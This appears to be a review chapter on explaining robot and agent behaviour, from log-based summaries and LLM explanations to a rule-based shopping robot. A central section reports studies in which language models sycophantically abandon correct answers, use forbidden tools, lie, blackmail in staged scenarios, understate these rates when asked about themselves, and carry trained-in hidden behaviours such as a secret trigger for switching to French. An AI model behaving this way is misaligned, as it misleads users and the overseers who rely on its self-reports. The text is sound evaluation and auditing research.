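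The system then looks for a short formula that is true in those states and false in the others. The formula has the form $c_1 \vee c_2 \vee \dots \vee c_k$, where $\vee$ means "or" and each $c_i$ joins a few predicates, or their negations, with "and". This is a covering problem, because each $c_i$ covers some of the states in $S_X$ and together they must cover the whole set. Finding a short formula quickly gets harder as the vocabulary grows, since 20 predicates allow more than a million combinations of true and false values. Engineers simplify formulas in the same way to reduce the number of gates in a circuit. Finally, the system replaces each predicate with its phrase and puts the phrases into a stock sentence.

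### One question worked through

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has two actions, going on and waiting, and a vocabulary of three predicates. Its log contains seven different situations:

| Situation | Carrying a parcel | Person ahead | Floor wet | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | go on |
| 2 | no | no | yes | go on |
| 3 | no | yes | no | wait |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | wait |
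| 5 | yes | no | no | go on |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | wait |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | wait |

A nurse asks the robot, "When do you wait?" It waits in situations 3, 4, 6 and 7. Listing all three conditions for each situation would be accurate but tedious. A shorter answer can start with "person ahead", which is true in situations 3, 4 and 7 and false whenever the robot goes on. It must also cover situation 6. "Floor wet" alone would also include situation 2, and "carrying a parcel" alone would also include situation 5, but the robot goes on in both. Combining the two conditions covers situation 6 without including any situation where the robot goes on. The robot therefore answers, "I wait when a person is ahead, or when I am carrying a parcel and the floor is wet."

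That sentence also covers a case missing from the log, in which the robot has a parcel, meets a person and finds the floor wet. The formula predicts that the robot will wait. This is a sensible guess, but the nurse can't tell from the answer that it is a guess. Excluding this case would make the answer much longer.

If the nurse asks "What do you do when the floor is wet?", the system selects situations 2, 4 and 6 and describes what the robot does in them. The robot goes on if it has no parcel and nobody is ahead, and otherwise it waits.

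The system answers "Why didn't you go on?" by comparing situations. Suppose the robot has just stopped in situation 6. The system looks for similar states in which the robot goes on, and finds situation 5, which differs only in that the floor is dry, and situation 2, which differs only in that the robot has no parcel. The robot can then answer that it stopped because the floor was wet and it was carrying a parcel. Here "because" means that the log contains nearby cases in which one of those conditions was absent and the robot went on, not that anyone has traced the decision through the controller. Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot, by contrast, answers "why" from the norms its planner uses.

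### Three demonstrations and an open question

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system in three domains. The first was a grid world, where the learned policy is a table, and the system grouped the table's entries into statements about when the agent takes each action. The second was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller, here a deep network, pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of positions and speeds, which are continuous, so the predicates had to turn ranges of numbers into phrases before the system could describe the pushes. The third was a robot with a hand-written program for inspecting parts. Asking this robot "why didn't you" is useful because the answer can name a condition in the program that had not yet been met, and an operator can then check the sensor responsible.

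They described the system as "facilitating fault diagnosis by non-experts" but reported no trial in which non-experts diagnosed a fault. The demonstrations showed that one method can produce readable answers for very different controllers, but not whether a listener could use those answers to predict what the robot would do or to notice that something was wrong with it.

The vocabulary is the most obvious weak point. The delivery robot's network might have learned to react to glare from the ceiling lights, which happens to appear on wet floors. The answer about wet floors would then sound right and predict well. But after a cleaner polishes the corridor, the robot stops on a dry floor with a parcel on board and nobody ahead. The predicates have the same values as in situation 5, where it goes on, so no formula built from them can distinguish the two cases. If the system uses the most common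 action in each state, the model also omits a few odd stops among dozens of normal trips. An engineer could add the predicate "the floor is shiny", but to think of it she would need to have more or less found the fault already.

### Rules that fit most of the time

McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, measured how closely a summary of a policy matched the policy itself. They trained a deep network to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal without stepping into lava, and it succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes. They then recorded 1,500 episodes, described each moment by the contents of the six squares in front of the agent, and fitted short "and/or" rules to predict its next action. The rules distinguished turning from moving forward with 80 per cent accuracy, and right turns from left turns with 84 per cent.

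Some rules were much more accurate than others. The rule that the agent turns when lava is straight ahead held 99 per cent of the time, but the rule that it turns when it faces a wall held only 58 per cent of the time. A few episodes in which the agent got stuck and kept driving at the same wall may account for many of the exceptions. The rules' limited vocabulary probably reduced accuracy too. The network received the whole grid as input, but the rules could describe only six squares, so they couldn't express a turn towards a goal that lay elsewhere.

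An accuracy figure also treats all mistakes alike. A person asking about safety mainly wants to know about the 1 per cent of cases in which the agent did not turn away from lava, and the rule "I turn when there is lava ahead" omits them. McCarthy and colleagues propose feeding such rules back to the agent as constraints, so that a rule describing what it nearly always does would become one it must follow. They tested neither this nor their suggestion that the rules would help with debugging. They consider a summary of the whole policy more robust for safety than Hayes and Shah's answers to particular questions, though they concede that a summary can miss nuances in individual decisions. The two approaches seem complementary, since a person who has never seen the robot go wrong does not yet know which questions to ask and could use the summary to find them.

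### Language models as interpreters

Templates produce stiff sentences, and newer systems leave the wording to a language model. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) still begin by fitting a model, in this case a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) trained to imitate the agent. To explain an action, they translate the path of tests that leads to it into plain text and give that text to a language model, along with a description of the task and a few worked examples.

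Their main test used a simulated search and rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers had written these strategies, so they knew the right explanation. The hardest cases were moments when both strategies led to the same next move. For agents that explored first, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of these cases when it was given the tree path. When it was given samples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about the behaviour, it identified the strategy in none of them and defaulted to the explanation that the robot was going straight to rescue work.

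Without a strong record of what the agent did, the language model attributed a reasonable motive to an agent that did not have it. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding faults, because faulty agents are the ones that do not act sensibly.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people from a university to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with explanations based on the tree path than with none, and did not differ significantly from the odds with explanations by a human expert. They were also 14 times higher than with explanations based on behaviour samples, and 18 times higher than with the tree path in stock phrases. Together, these ratios suggest that the two weaker kinds of explanation left people worse at predicting than if they had read nothing. The result for stock phrases raises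 doubts about Hayes and Shah's approach, although their system shortens the formula before putting it into words.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on behaviour samples, despite the large difference in prediction. In interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more anyway, because they thought it could be true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably detect facts that the language model had invented.

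A larger study found a similar split between what people liked and what they knew. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had a language model summarise the whole policy. Six graduate students who trained such agents watched videos and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries captured about 81 per cent of the students' points, and the students endorsed about 82 per cent of the model's points, counting partial matches as half in both cases. All six rejected one statement, that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which cannot be determined by watching the agent move.

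Admoni and colleagues also compared the written summaries with video highlights, with 192 participants recruited online. About three-quarters thought the text was better for understanding the agent. One participant, puzzled by an agent's odd turns, wrote that "the summary explains why", though the language model had seen only a record of observations, actions and rewards. When participants were asked to identify the agent a summary described, those with text did no better than those with video on any of three agents. For one agent, which could see only nearby squares, those with text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

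There is less evidence on finding faults. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) introduces a system that narrates a real robot's experience in three modes, much like Veloso's levels of detail. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention, info mode gives a short account without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes everything. According to the paper, the narration made recovery from failures more efficient. That result is closer to what a hospital needs than a preference rating, but users already know where to look when a robot has visibly failed, and they may not when a policy does the wrong thing smoothly.

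Follow-up questions may help when an agent behaves unexpectedly. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the decision-tree work, Zhang, Guo and colleagues let five people chat with the language model after they read its explanation. They mostly found the chat unhelpful when the agent behaved as they expected, and helpful when it explored every room before rescuing anyone. With only 20 responses, this is weak evidence, but it fits people's tendency to ask questions when something surprises them.

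Users could also ask counterfactual questions in the chat, such as what the agent would have done if there had been no rubble. The language model answered from the tree path and the conversation so far, and nobody tested the answer by running the agent without the rubble. The answer could therefore be wrong about the tree as well as the agent. Where a simulator is available, removing the rubble and rerunning the policy is more reliable.

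## Asking a language model what it would do

Hayes and Shah's robot answered from a log of what its controller had done. Anyone can question a language model in plain words, without a log or a list of predicates. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant built on such a model whether it would give up a correct dose if a doctor insisted on another. The model may well reply that it would politely stand by the correct dose. This reply may not reflect any special knowledge of how the model behaves, even though the same network would generate its response to the doctor. The network learned from a great deal of text about AI assistants, and a description of assistants in general would sound just like a description of this one.

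*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether a model's predictions of its own behaviour draw on information about itself or on general expectations about AI agents. The study measured how often models did certain things, asked the models to predict those rates, and then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's predictions draw on information about itself, they should match its behaviour better when the question is about itself than when it is about agents in general.

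### Scoring one prediction

The study used nine behavioural evaluations, which are sets of test situations with a fixed way of recording what a model does. Five cover misconduct: giving in to a user who is wrong, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, using a forbidden tool under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail or similar acts in staged company scenarios. Two measure how often an airline's customer-service agent breaks policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. The other two measure demographic bias and accuracy on exam questions. The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off.

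The evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes closest to the pharmacist's question. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and if it is right, the user insists that another option is correct. Each of 57 exam subjects has 20 questions, and the measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. To get a prediction, Blandfort and Pawar describe the situation and ask in how many cases out of 100 the model would change its answer. They then compare the predicted rates $\hat{y}_i$ with the measured rates $y_i$ using the Pearson correlation,

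$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where a bar marks an average. Suppose a model gives in 10 per cent of the time in law, 30 per cent in physics and 50 per cent in history, and predicts 20, 30 and 25. It has correctly put law lowest but has the other two in the wrong order, and $r$ is 0.5. Its predictions are also 5 points too low on average. The study reports this signed bias separately, because predictions can have the right order and still be far too low.

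Llama-3.3-70B, one of the medium-sized models, predicted 0 per cent for every subject. A constant prediction has no defined correlation, so it counts as zero in the averages. When the model saw the actual exam questions and the user's objections, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its behaviour. The average measured rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama for a prediction, had a correlation of +0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

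Even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions is uncertain. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling $c$ for each model on each evaluation, which is the highest correlation that the measurement error allows. They left out cases where the error obscured the real differences, and nine where the model never misbehaved, so there was no order to predict.

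They also checked how much a model could know about itself that wasn't equally true of other models. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the ceiling, then $1 - (r_{\text{pool}}/c)^2$ estimates the share of the reliable variation that is specific to that model. With a correlation of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is about 0.21. The measured share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. A failure of self-knowledge therefore means much more for airline policy than for exam accuracy, where there is little specific to each model to know.

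### The same question about a generic agent

The averages over all models and evaluations were:

| What the question contained | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When a model was given only a description, its account of itself was almost useless. Its predictions improved when it saw the test items, but asking about agents in general with the same items worked just as well. The general question scored +0.28 and the question about the model itself scored +0.24, but this difference is within the margin of error and doesn't show that the general question is more accurate.

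The +0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging, which cancels out some of the errors in individual answers. A fairer test compares one model's answers with the behaviour of every model in turn. In that test, answers based on the exact items correlated +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

Giving models a record of their own behaviour didn't reveal hidden self-knowledge either. After seeing their measured rates in some situations, the models predicted their rates in the rest, and these predictions scored +0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 from the same records. When six of the models each read the records of all six, they predicted their own behaviour no better than that of the others. The useful information was in the record, much as the answers in Hayes and Shah's work depended on the robot's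 log.

The subject of the final question still made no difference to accuracy when Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without "you", a word that might prompt a model to imagine itself even when the question is about agents in general. The tests in which a model acts over many steps raise a more serious concern. Even the version with the exact items showed only the opening situation, so poor predictions may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

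Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, but that their training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. That would explain why a model's answers about what it would do are stable when someone repeats the question, resemble other models' answers, and fit every model about equally well.

### "I would not"

Asking about the model itself had one consistent effect: it made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent, or 9 points lower with the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had correctly predicted beforehand that self-reports would understate the measured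 rates.

Models understated their use of forbidden tools the most. Their self-reports were 42 percentage points too low on average, and every model predicted that it would never use one. Some self-reports fell when the question included a fuller explanation of the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose wrong answers for extra points 75 per cent of the time on average, but its prediction fell to zero when the question stated that the test measured this behaviour.

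Blandfort and Pawar tried several techniques that survey researchers use to get people to admit embarrassing things. In one, the model reports how many actions on a list it would take, without saying which. The correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.00. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, produced a correlation of about +0.47 for one model on forbidden tools, but the other models still denied everything or gave answers unrelated to their behaviour.

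The wording of the replies suggests that the models were often stating a rule rather than being deceitful. Of their answers to the descriptive "would you?" questions, 72 per cent were exactly zero. That fell to 49 per cent when only the subject of the question changed to a generic agent, and in some cases the same model's reasoning was that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user. A driver who says "I don't speed" may likewise be stating a rule rather than reporting last week's driving. But the pharmacist needs to know what will happen when the doctor insists, and a stated rule doesn't tell her that.

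### Bigger models and extra training

Larger models did not clearly give better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across the twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports, but with so few models the trend could be chance. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three frontier models. It also improved their predictions about generic agents, so they seem to have become better at working out what assistants do.

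Blandfort and Pawar tested whether developers could train self-knowledge into a model by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. Each model was trained to predict how much more often it endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This difference varies a good deal between models. The training had limited success. In one version, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its newly measured behaviour rose from +0.47 to +0.84 on categories absent from training.

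However, the training also changed the behaviour. A closely related version of the training shifted Llama's yes-or-no gap by 0.27 and Gemma's by only 0.05. The fine-tuned Llama was partly describing its behaviour before the training. Measuring the behaviour again and retraining on the new record might shift it once more, and the process settles only if retraining eventually stops changing the behaviour.

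The skill also did not transfer. A different kind of training, in which models learned to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, raised Llama's accuracy from 46 to 74 per cent, but its self-reports about rates across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that the network computes its next reply while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer, whereas a rate over hundreds of situations is not present in the network at any one moment.

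*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports the view that such gains come from the data. Two small models became better at judging claims about their own behaviour after training. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well at judging those claims, so the models had no advantage in judging themselves.

### Where stated values do predict

Some studies find that a model's stated preferences do predict its behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between two donation recipients at a time, from a set of 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to give to. The rankings from the models' choices and from their advice correlated between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations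 from 0.57 to 0.83.

These figures are very high, but choosing between two names and recommending one of them are nearly the same task. The link was weaker on other tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no relationship. The largest benefit was under one percentage point. They found no effect on longer tasks with software tools, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

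The study also had no comparison with other models. If most models favour the same charities, another model's ranking might predict the advice just as well. Blandfort and Pawar make this criticism of earlier work on both sides of the question. The stated preferences can still be useful for predicting advice, but without the comparison it is unclear whether they provide information specific to a particular model.

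Other work finds the same weakness when the task changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings that predicted 94 per cent of seven models' further stated choices, but, as the title indicates, the preferences did not work as incentives. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment in questionnaire-style tasks than in strategic games, so the questionnaires again gave too flattering a picture.

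Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that how well a model's answers predict its behaviour depends on what it is asked and when. They asked eleven models either broad personality questions or questions about the exact behaviour to be tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at an average of +0.40 across three tasks, about as high as for people. Answers to the personality questions did not predict behaviour.

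They then moved the questions and the test into separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from +0.47 to −0.07. When both were in one conversation, the model could read its earlier answer, which apparently influenced what it did next. For honesty, which they measured through the model's confidence in its answers, the correlation fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. Something therefore seems to persist outside the conversation, though only two of the eleven models kept a clear positive correlation over all the tasks. These correlations describe how one model varies with its settings and instructions, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model is more likely to misbehave. The experiment also lacked a generic-agent control.

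Comparisons between models also give little reason to trust self-reports. Across 25 models, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between self-ratings and people's ratings of how the models behaved. People and an automated judge agreed at 0.51, so the models' behavior did differ in ways that could be detected. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some traits, models that rated themselves higher scored lower in realistic scenarios. Studies may disagree partly because they ask questions in different forms. Forced choices can mix a model's preferences with effects of the format, so Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models with several question formats.

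### Teaching a model to name what it learned

The best evidence that a network contains reportable information about itself comes from models altered to report it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave known quirks, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, to hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made the copies describe their quirks. They tested it on 56 other models that had been given hidden behaviours and trained not to disclose them. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool, though it had ten guesses per model.

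Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a new adapter for each model they want to examine. They start from the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it reads. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(P_i) - h_\ell(N_i)\big],$$

where $h_\ell(P_i)$ is the activation on an example from the model's fine-tuning data and $h_\ell(N_i)$ the activation on an ordinary prompt. The difference $v_\ell$ should represent what fine-tuning taught the model. Training then pushes the model's activations towards $v_\ell$ while it answers general questions such as whether there is anything unusual about its replies. A further term keeps it describing the behaviour in normal English, since otherwise a model that has learned to switch to French may simply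 start answering in French.

The test covered seven hidden behaviours and one model with no hidden behaviour, using 100 questions with five answers each. A question counted as a hit if at least one of its five answers named the behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the adapter by Shenoy and colleagues, and the share of all answers that named a false behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.29. An auditor who doesn't know which of the five answers to believe would still get many false leads.

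The method uses the fine-tuning data, so the adapter might only be summarising it. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this with a model that was learning to reply in French whenever a secret marker appeared. Early in training, when the model had seen the data but seldom switched to French, the hit rate was at most 0.08. Once it switched reliably, the rate rose above 0.50, so the reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. The reports were much less reliable about when the behaviour occurs, and often included an invented trigger, such as a user's greeting in Spanish.

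This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results. An implanted quirk is unlike anything assistants normally do, so the model cannot get the right answer from a general picture of assistants. The task is also easier in one respect, because the model only has to name one behaviour, not say how often it occurs in each situation. And an ordinary user talks to a model without the adapter. The pharmacist has neither the model's weights nor its training data, and the answer "I sometimes give in" would not tell her whether a senior doctor's insistence is enough to make the model give in.

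### When to sample instead

The assistant's assurance that it would keep to the right dose is reasonable evidence of how an AI assistant is supposed to behave, but the pharmacist can learn very little from it about whether this one will. The assurance probably also makes the assistant sound more reliable than it is. If she can only ask, she should describe the exact case and ask how often a capable AI assistant would give in. Blandfort and Pawar found that answers to this kind of question were about as accurate as an assistant's answers about itself, and less biased.

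It is better to run the case. She can ask for a dose, object as the doctor would, and count how often the assistant changes a correct answer. Each trial needs a new conversation in which she doesn't first ask what the assistant would do, because the results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the answer could influence the test. If a fault occurs 10 per cent of the time, the probability of seeing it at least once in twenty trials is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. If it occurs 1 per cent of the time, the probability is only 18 per cent, so twenty good replies are weak reassurance when a single wrong dose could kill. Experts can also test draft rules by sampling replies in this way.

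Sampling loses its advantage when the trials only resemble the real case. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write 25 scenarios from each description, ran each scenario twice, and used the results to predict behaviour in the original tests. The correlation was +0.14, below the +0.24 from asking the tested model about the exact items. Showing the scenario writer the original items did not help; the correlation was +0.11.

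The exception was the set of staged company scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. There, sampling from the description alone reached +0.56 and was the best method. With the original items to copy, it fell to +0.27. The copies reproduced the look of an email inbox but seldom the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly every copy of the lethal scenario, though some had chosen the harmful action up to 85 per cent of the time in the original. The pharmacist's trials should therefore keep whatever makes the real case hard, perhaps the doctor's seniority or a patient who is getting worse.

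When a situation is too long or costly to run many times, measurements of similar models can help. The average behaviour of the other models correlated with a model's own at +0.53 overall, but at −0.09 for breaking airline policy, where models differ most. Asking the model can at least suggest which situations to test when trials are limited. When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked in which one the model was more likely to act, its answers correlated with its behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 when they asked how often it would act. The pharmacist could ask whether a senior doctor or a frightened relative would be harder to resist, and start her trials with that person.

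## A shopping robot that explains its rules and accepts new ones

The shopping robot that Kasenberg and colleagues built in simulation answers questions using the same rules that its planner uses to choose actions. By contrast, a language model's description of its own behaviour may not depend on how that particular model works. A person can also change the robot's rules during the conversation.

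The robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch from a shop, but the robot has only enough money for one. It can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave the shop. Nothing physically stops it from leaving with goods it has not paid for, so it needs a rule against that.

### Two rules and a ranking

Kasenberg and colleagues write the rules in an extended temporal logic that they call violation enumeration language:

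$$\langle o\rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{leave}\wedge\textit{holding}(o)\wedge\neg\textit{bought}(o))$$

$$\langle o\rangle.\ \mathbf{F}\,(\textit{leave}\wedge\textit{holding}(o))$$

The upper formula bans theft by requiring that the robot never leave while holding an object $o$ that it has not bought. The lower one, the shopping rule, requires the robot to eventually leave while holding $o$. The prefix $\langle o\rangle$ makes the planner test the rule on each object separately and count the failures. Returning with only the glasses counts as one failure, and returning with nothing counts as two. If the rule were all-or-nothing, both outcomes would fail it equally, and the robot would have no reason to buy the glasses.

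Each rule has a rank and a weight. Rules of equal rank trade off in proportion to their weights, as the simulated vacuum cleaner's norms did. The planner compares two trajectories by their violations of the highest-ranked rules and looks at the next rank down only if the two tie, so rules of different rank do not trade off. The ban on theft ranks above the shopping rule.

As an illustration, these definitions give the following counts for the shop:

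| Trajectory | Items stolen | Items left behind | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |

The planner compares thefts first, which rules out the last two rows, and then picks the option that leaves the fewest items behind. Buying the glasses and buying the watch tie at (0, 1). In the published dialogues, the robot buys the glasses.

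The robot still refuses to steal even if a single theft would secure a thousand items that it would otherwise have to leave behind. The planner compares (1, 0) with (0, 1000), and because 0 thefts is better than 1, it never compares the second numbers. A fixed weight cannot guarantee this, just as the hospital's fixed penalty could not keep its robot out of the ward once parcels were worth more. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) point out in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* that a designer may not know in advance how many objects there will be, which makes it hard to choose a weight that is sure to be large enough.

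Strict ranking can also make the robot far too cautious. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner compares expected results. If the till had a one-in-a-million chance of failing to record a payment, the robot would leave without the glasses to avoid the tiny risk of theft that came with buying them.

Rules about a whole trip also require memory. For each rule, the program builds a small state machine that records the relevant history, such as whether the robot has already walked out with unpaid goods. It adds these records to the description of the shop so that the planner can work from the current state alone. The program derives what to add from the rule, whereas in the parking problem that Abel and colleagues posed, the designer had to know this. However, the running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. On a poster about the same work, Kasenberg and colleagues listed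 the planner's efficiency as an open problem and called the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

### Answering "why"

When the owner asks a "why" question, the robot first checks the premise. If the owner asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. If the premise is true, the planner looks for a trajectory that would have made it false. No trajectory lets the robot buy both items, so when the owner asks why it didn't buy everything, it answers that this was impossible. If such a trajectory exists, the planner adds the opposite of the premise as a temporary rule with priority over all the others, plans again, and compares the new trajectory with the real one.

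Suppose the owner asks why the robot did not leave the store with everything. Under the temporary rule, it must leave with both items, and the least bad way to do that is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". The owner can then ask how it would have done so, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

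The robot also acknowledges when two options are tied, rather than inventing a reason for its choice. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. If questioned further, it describes buying the watch instead.

Hayes and Shah's system answered from an estimate of the policy, whereas this one reruns the planner that made the decision. Its answers are therefore accurate as long as its model of the shop is accurate and, as the explanation method requires, actions have predictable results. However, Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not try to find out what in the environment made an alternative impossible. An owner told only "It was impossible" might not realise that she could solve the problem with a little more cash.

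### "You must not", "suppose" and "make it so"

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg and colleagues let the owner change the rules with a few set phrases. "You must" or "you should" adds a requirement, and "you mustn't" or "you can't" adds a prohibition. "You don't have to" removes a requirement, and "you may" removes a prohibition.

In one dialogue after the shopping trip, the owner says, "You must not leave the store." The robot says "Okay" and, when asked, lists the new rule along with the other two. Asked which rules it broke, it says that it left without the watch and that it left the store, though leaving the store was not against the rules at the time. The command makes the robot rescore its finished trip under the new rules, without planning another trip.

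The system ranks each new rule above all the earlier ones, so it now prefers plans with the fewest departures, then the fewest thefts, then the fewest items left behind. Buying the glasses and leaving scores (1, 0, 1), while staying inside scores (0, 0, 2), so the robot would stay in the shop for ever. Buying the glasses without leaving would not improve the score, because the shopping rule counts only what the robot holds as it leaves. The owner may have meant "wait for me", but neither the "Okay" nor the list of rules would have alerted her to the problem. The list puts the new rule last, although it outranks the others. She can cancel the new rule by saying, "You may leave the store."

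A safer way to change the rules is to begin with "suppose". In another dialogue, the owner says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." This time the robot plans again, with only the ban on theft in force, and reports that it would have left the store and broken no rules. The owner says "Make it so", and the robot adopts the rule change without making the hypothetical trip.

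An owner who tells the robot that it needn't bring everything may well mean that one item is enough. But deleting the shopping rule removes the robot's only reason to buy anything, so it leaves with nothing. "Suppose" lets the owner discover this before changing the rule, without having to understand the logic.

None of these dialogues continues to a second trip, so they don't show the robot following a new rule. In this small world, the planner's design gives good grounds for expecting that it would, because the planner works from whatever rules are on the list and there is no separately learned policy that would also have to be changed.

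### Testing the explanations on readers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations, but not the commands, on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 89 participants with usable data each read five transcripts in one of three versions. The first version had the robot's real answers. The second kept their content but inserted the logical formulas almost word for word, so the robot spoke of breaking the rule "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The third had vague, hand-written answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules.

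Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The version they read accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in the first rating ($F(2,86)=14.26$, $p<0.001$), 28 per cent in the second ($F=16.82$, $p<0.001$) and 12 per cent in the third ($F=5.70$, $p=0.005$). The real answers scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the two ratings of understanding. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the formula version ($p=0.004$), but the difference from the vague version fell just short of significance ($p=0.060$). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless counted their prediction about trust as confirmed.

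These results show that readable sentences are better than raw formulas, which is useful but unsurprising. They do not show that readers could predict the robot's next trip, and Zhang and colleagues' later experiment found that people may like an explanation without learning much from it. Kasenberg and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that the study does not show that the explanation algorithm itself is useful, because all three versions used it. Nobody in the study gave the robot a rule, so there is no evidence on whether ordinary users would think to say "suppose" first.

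### Who may change a rule

Ranking the newest rule highest is convenient for correcting mistakes, but it can undo the ranking that kept the robot from stealing. If the owner, annoyed about the watch, says, "You must leave the store while holding everything," and the system stores this as a new rule, it outranks the ban on theft. The robot would then buy the glasses and steal the watch, although the owner never mentioned theft, because leaving with only the glasses would break the new rule.

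Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could work out what it would do with the new rule at each possible rank, then ask which result the owner prefers. With "you must not leave the store", the robot would stay inside if the rule ranked at the top or just below the ban on theft. If the rule ranked below the shopping rule, the robot would buy the glasses and leave. The owner would then choose between two outcomes, which is much easier than assigning a number to a rule. With many rules, the robot would have more ranks to try, but it would only need to mention those that led to different behaviour.

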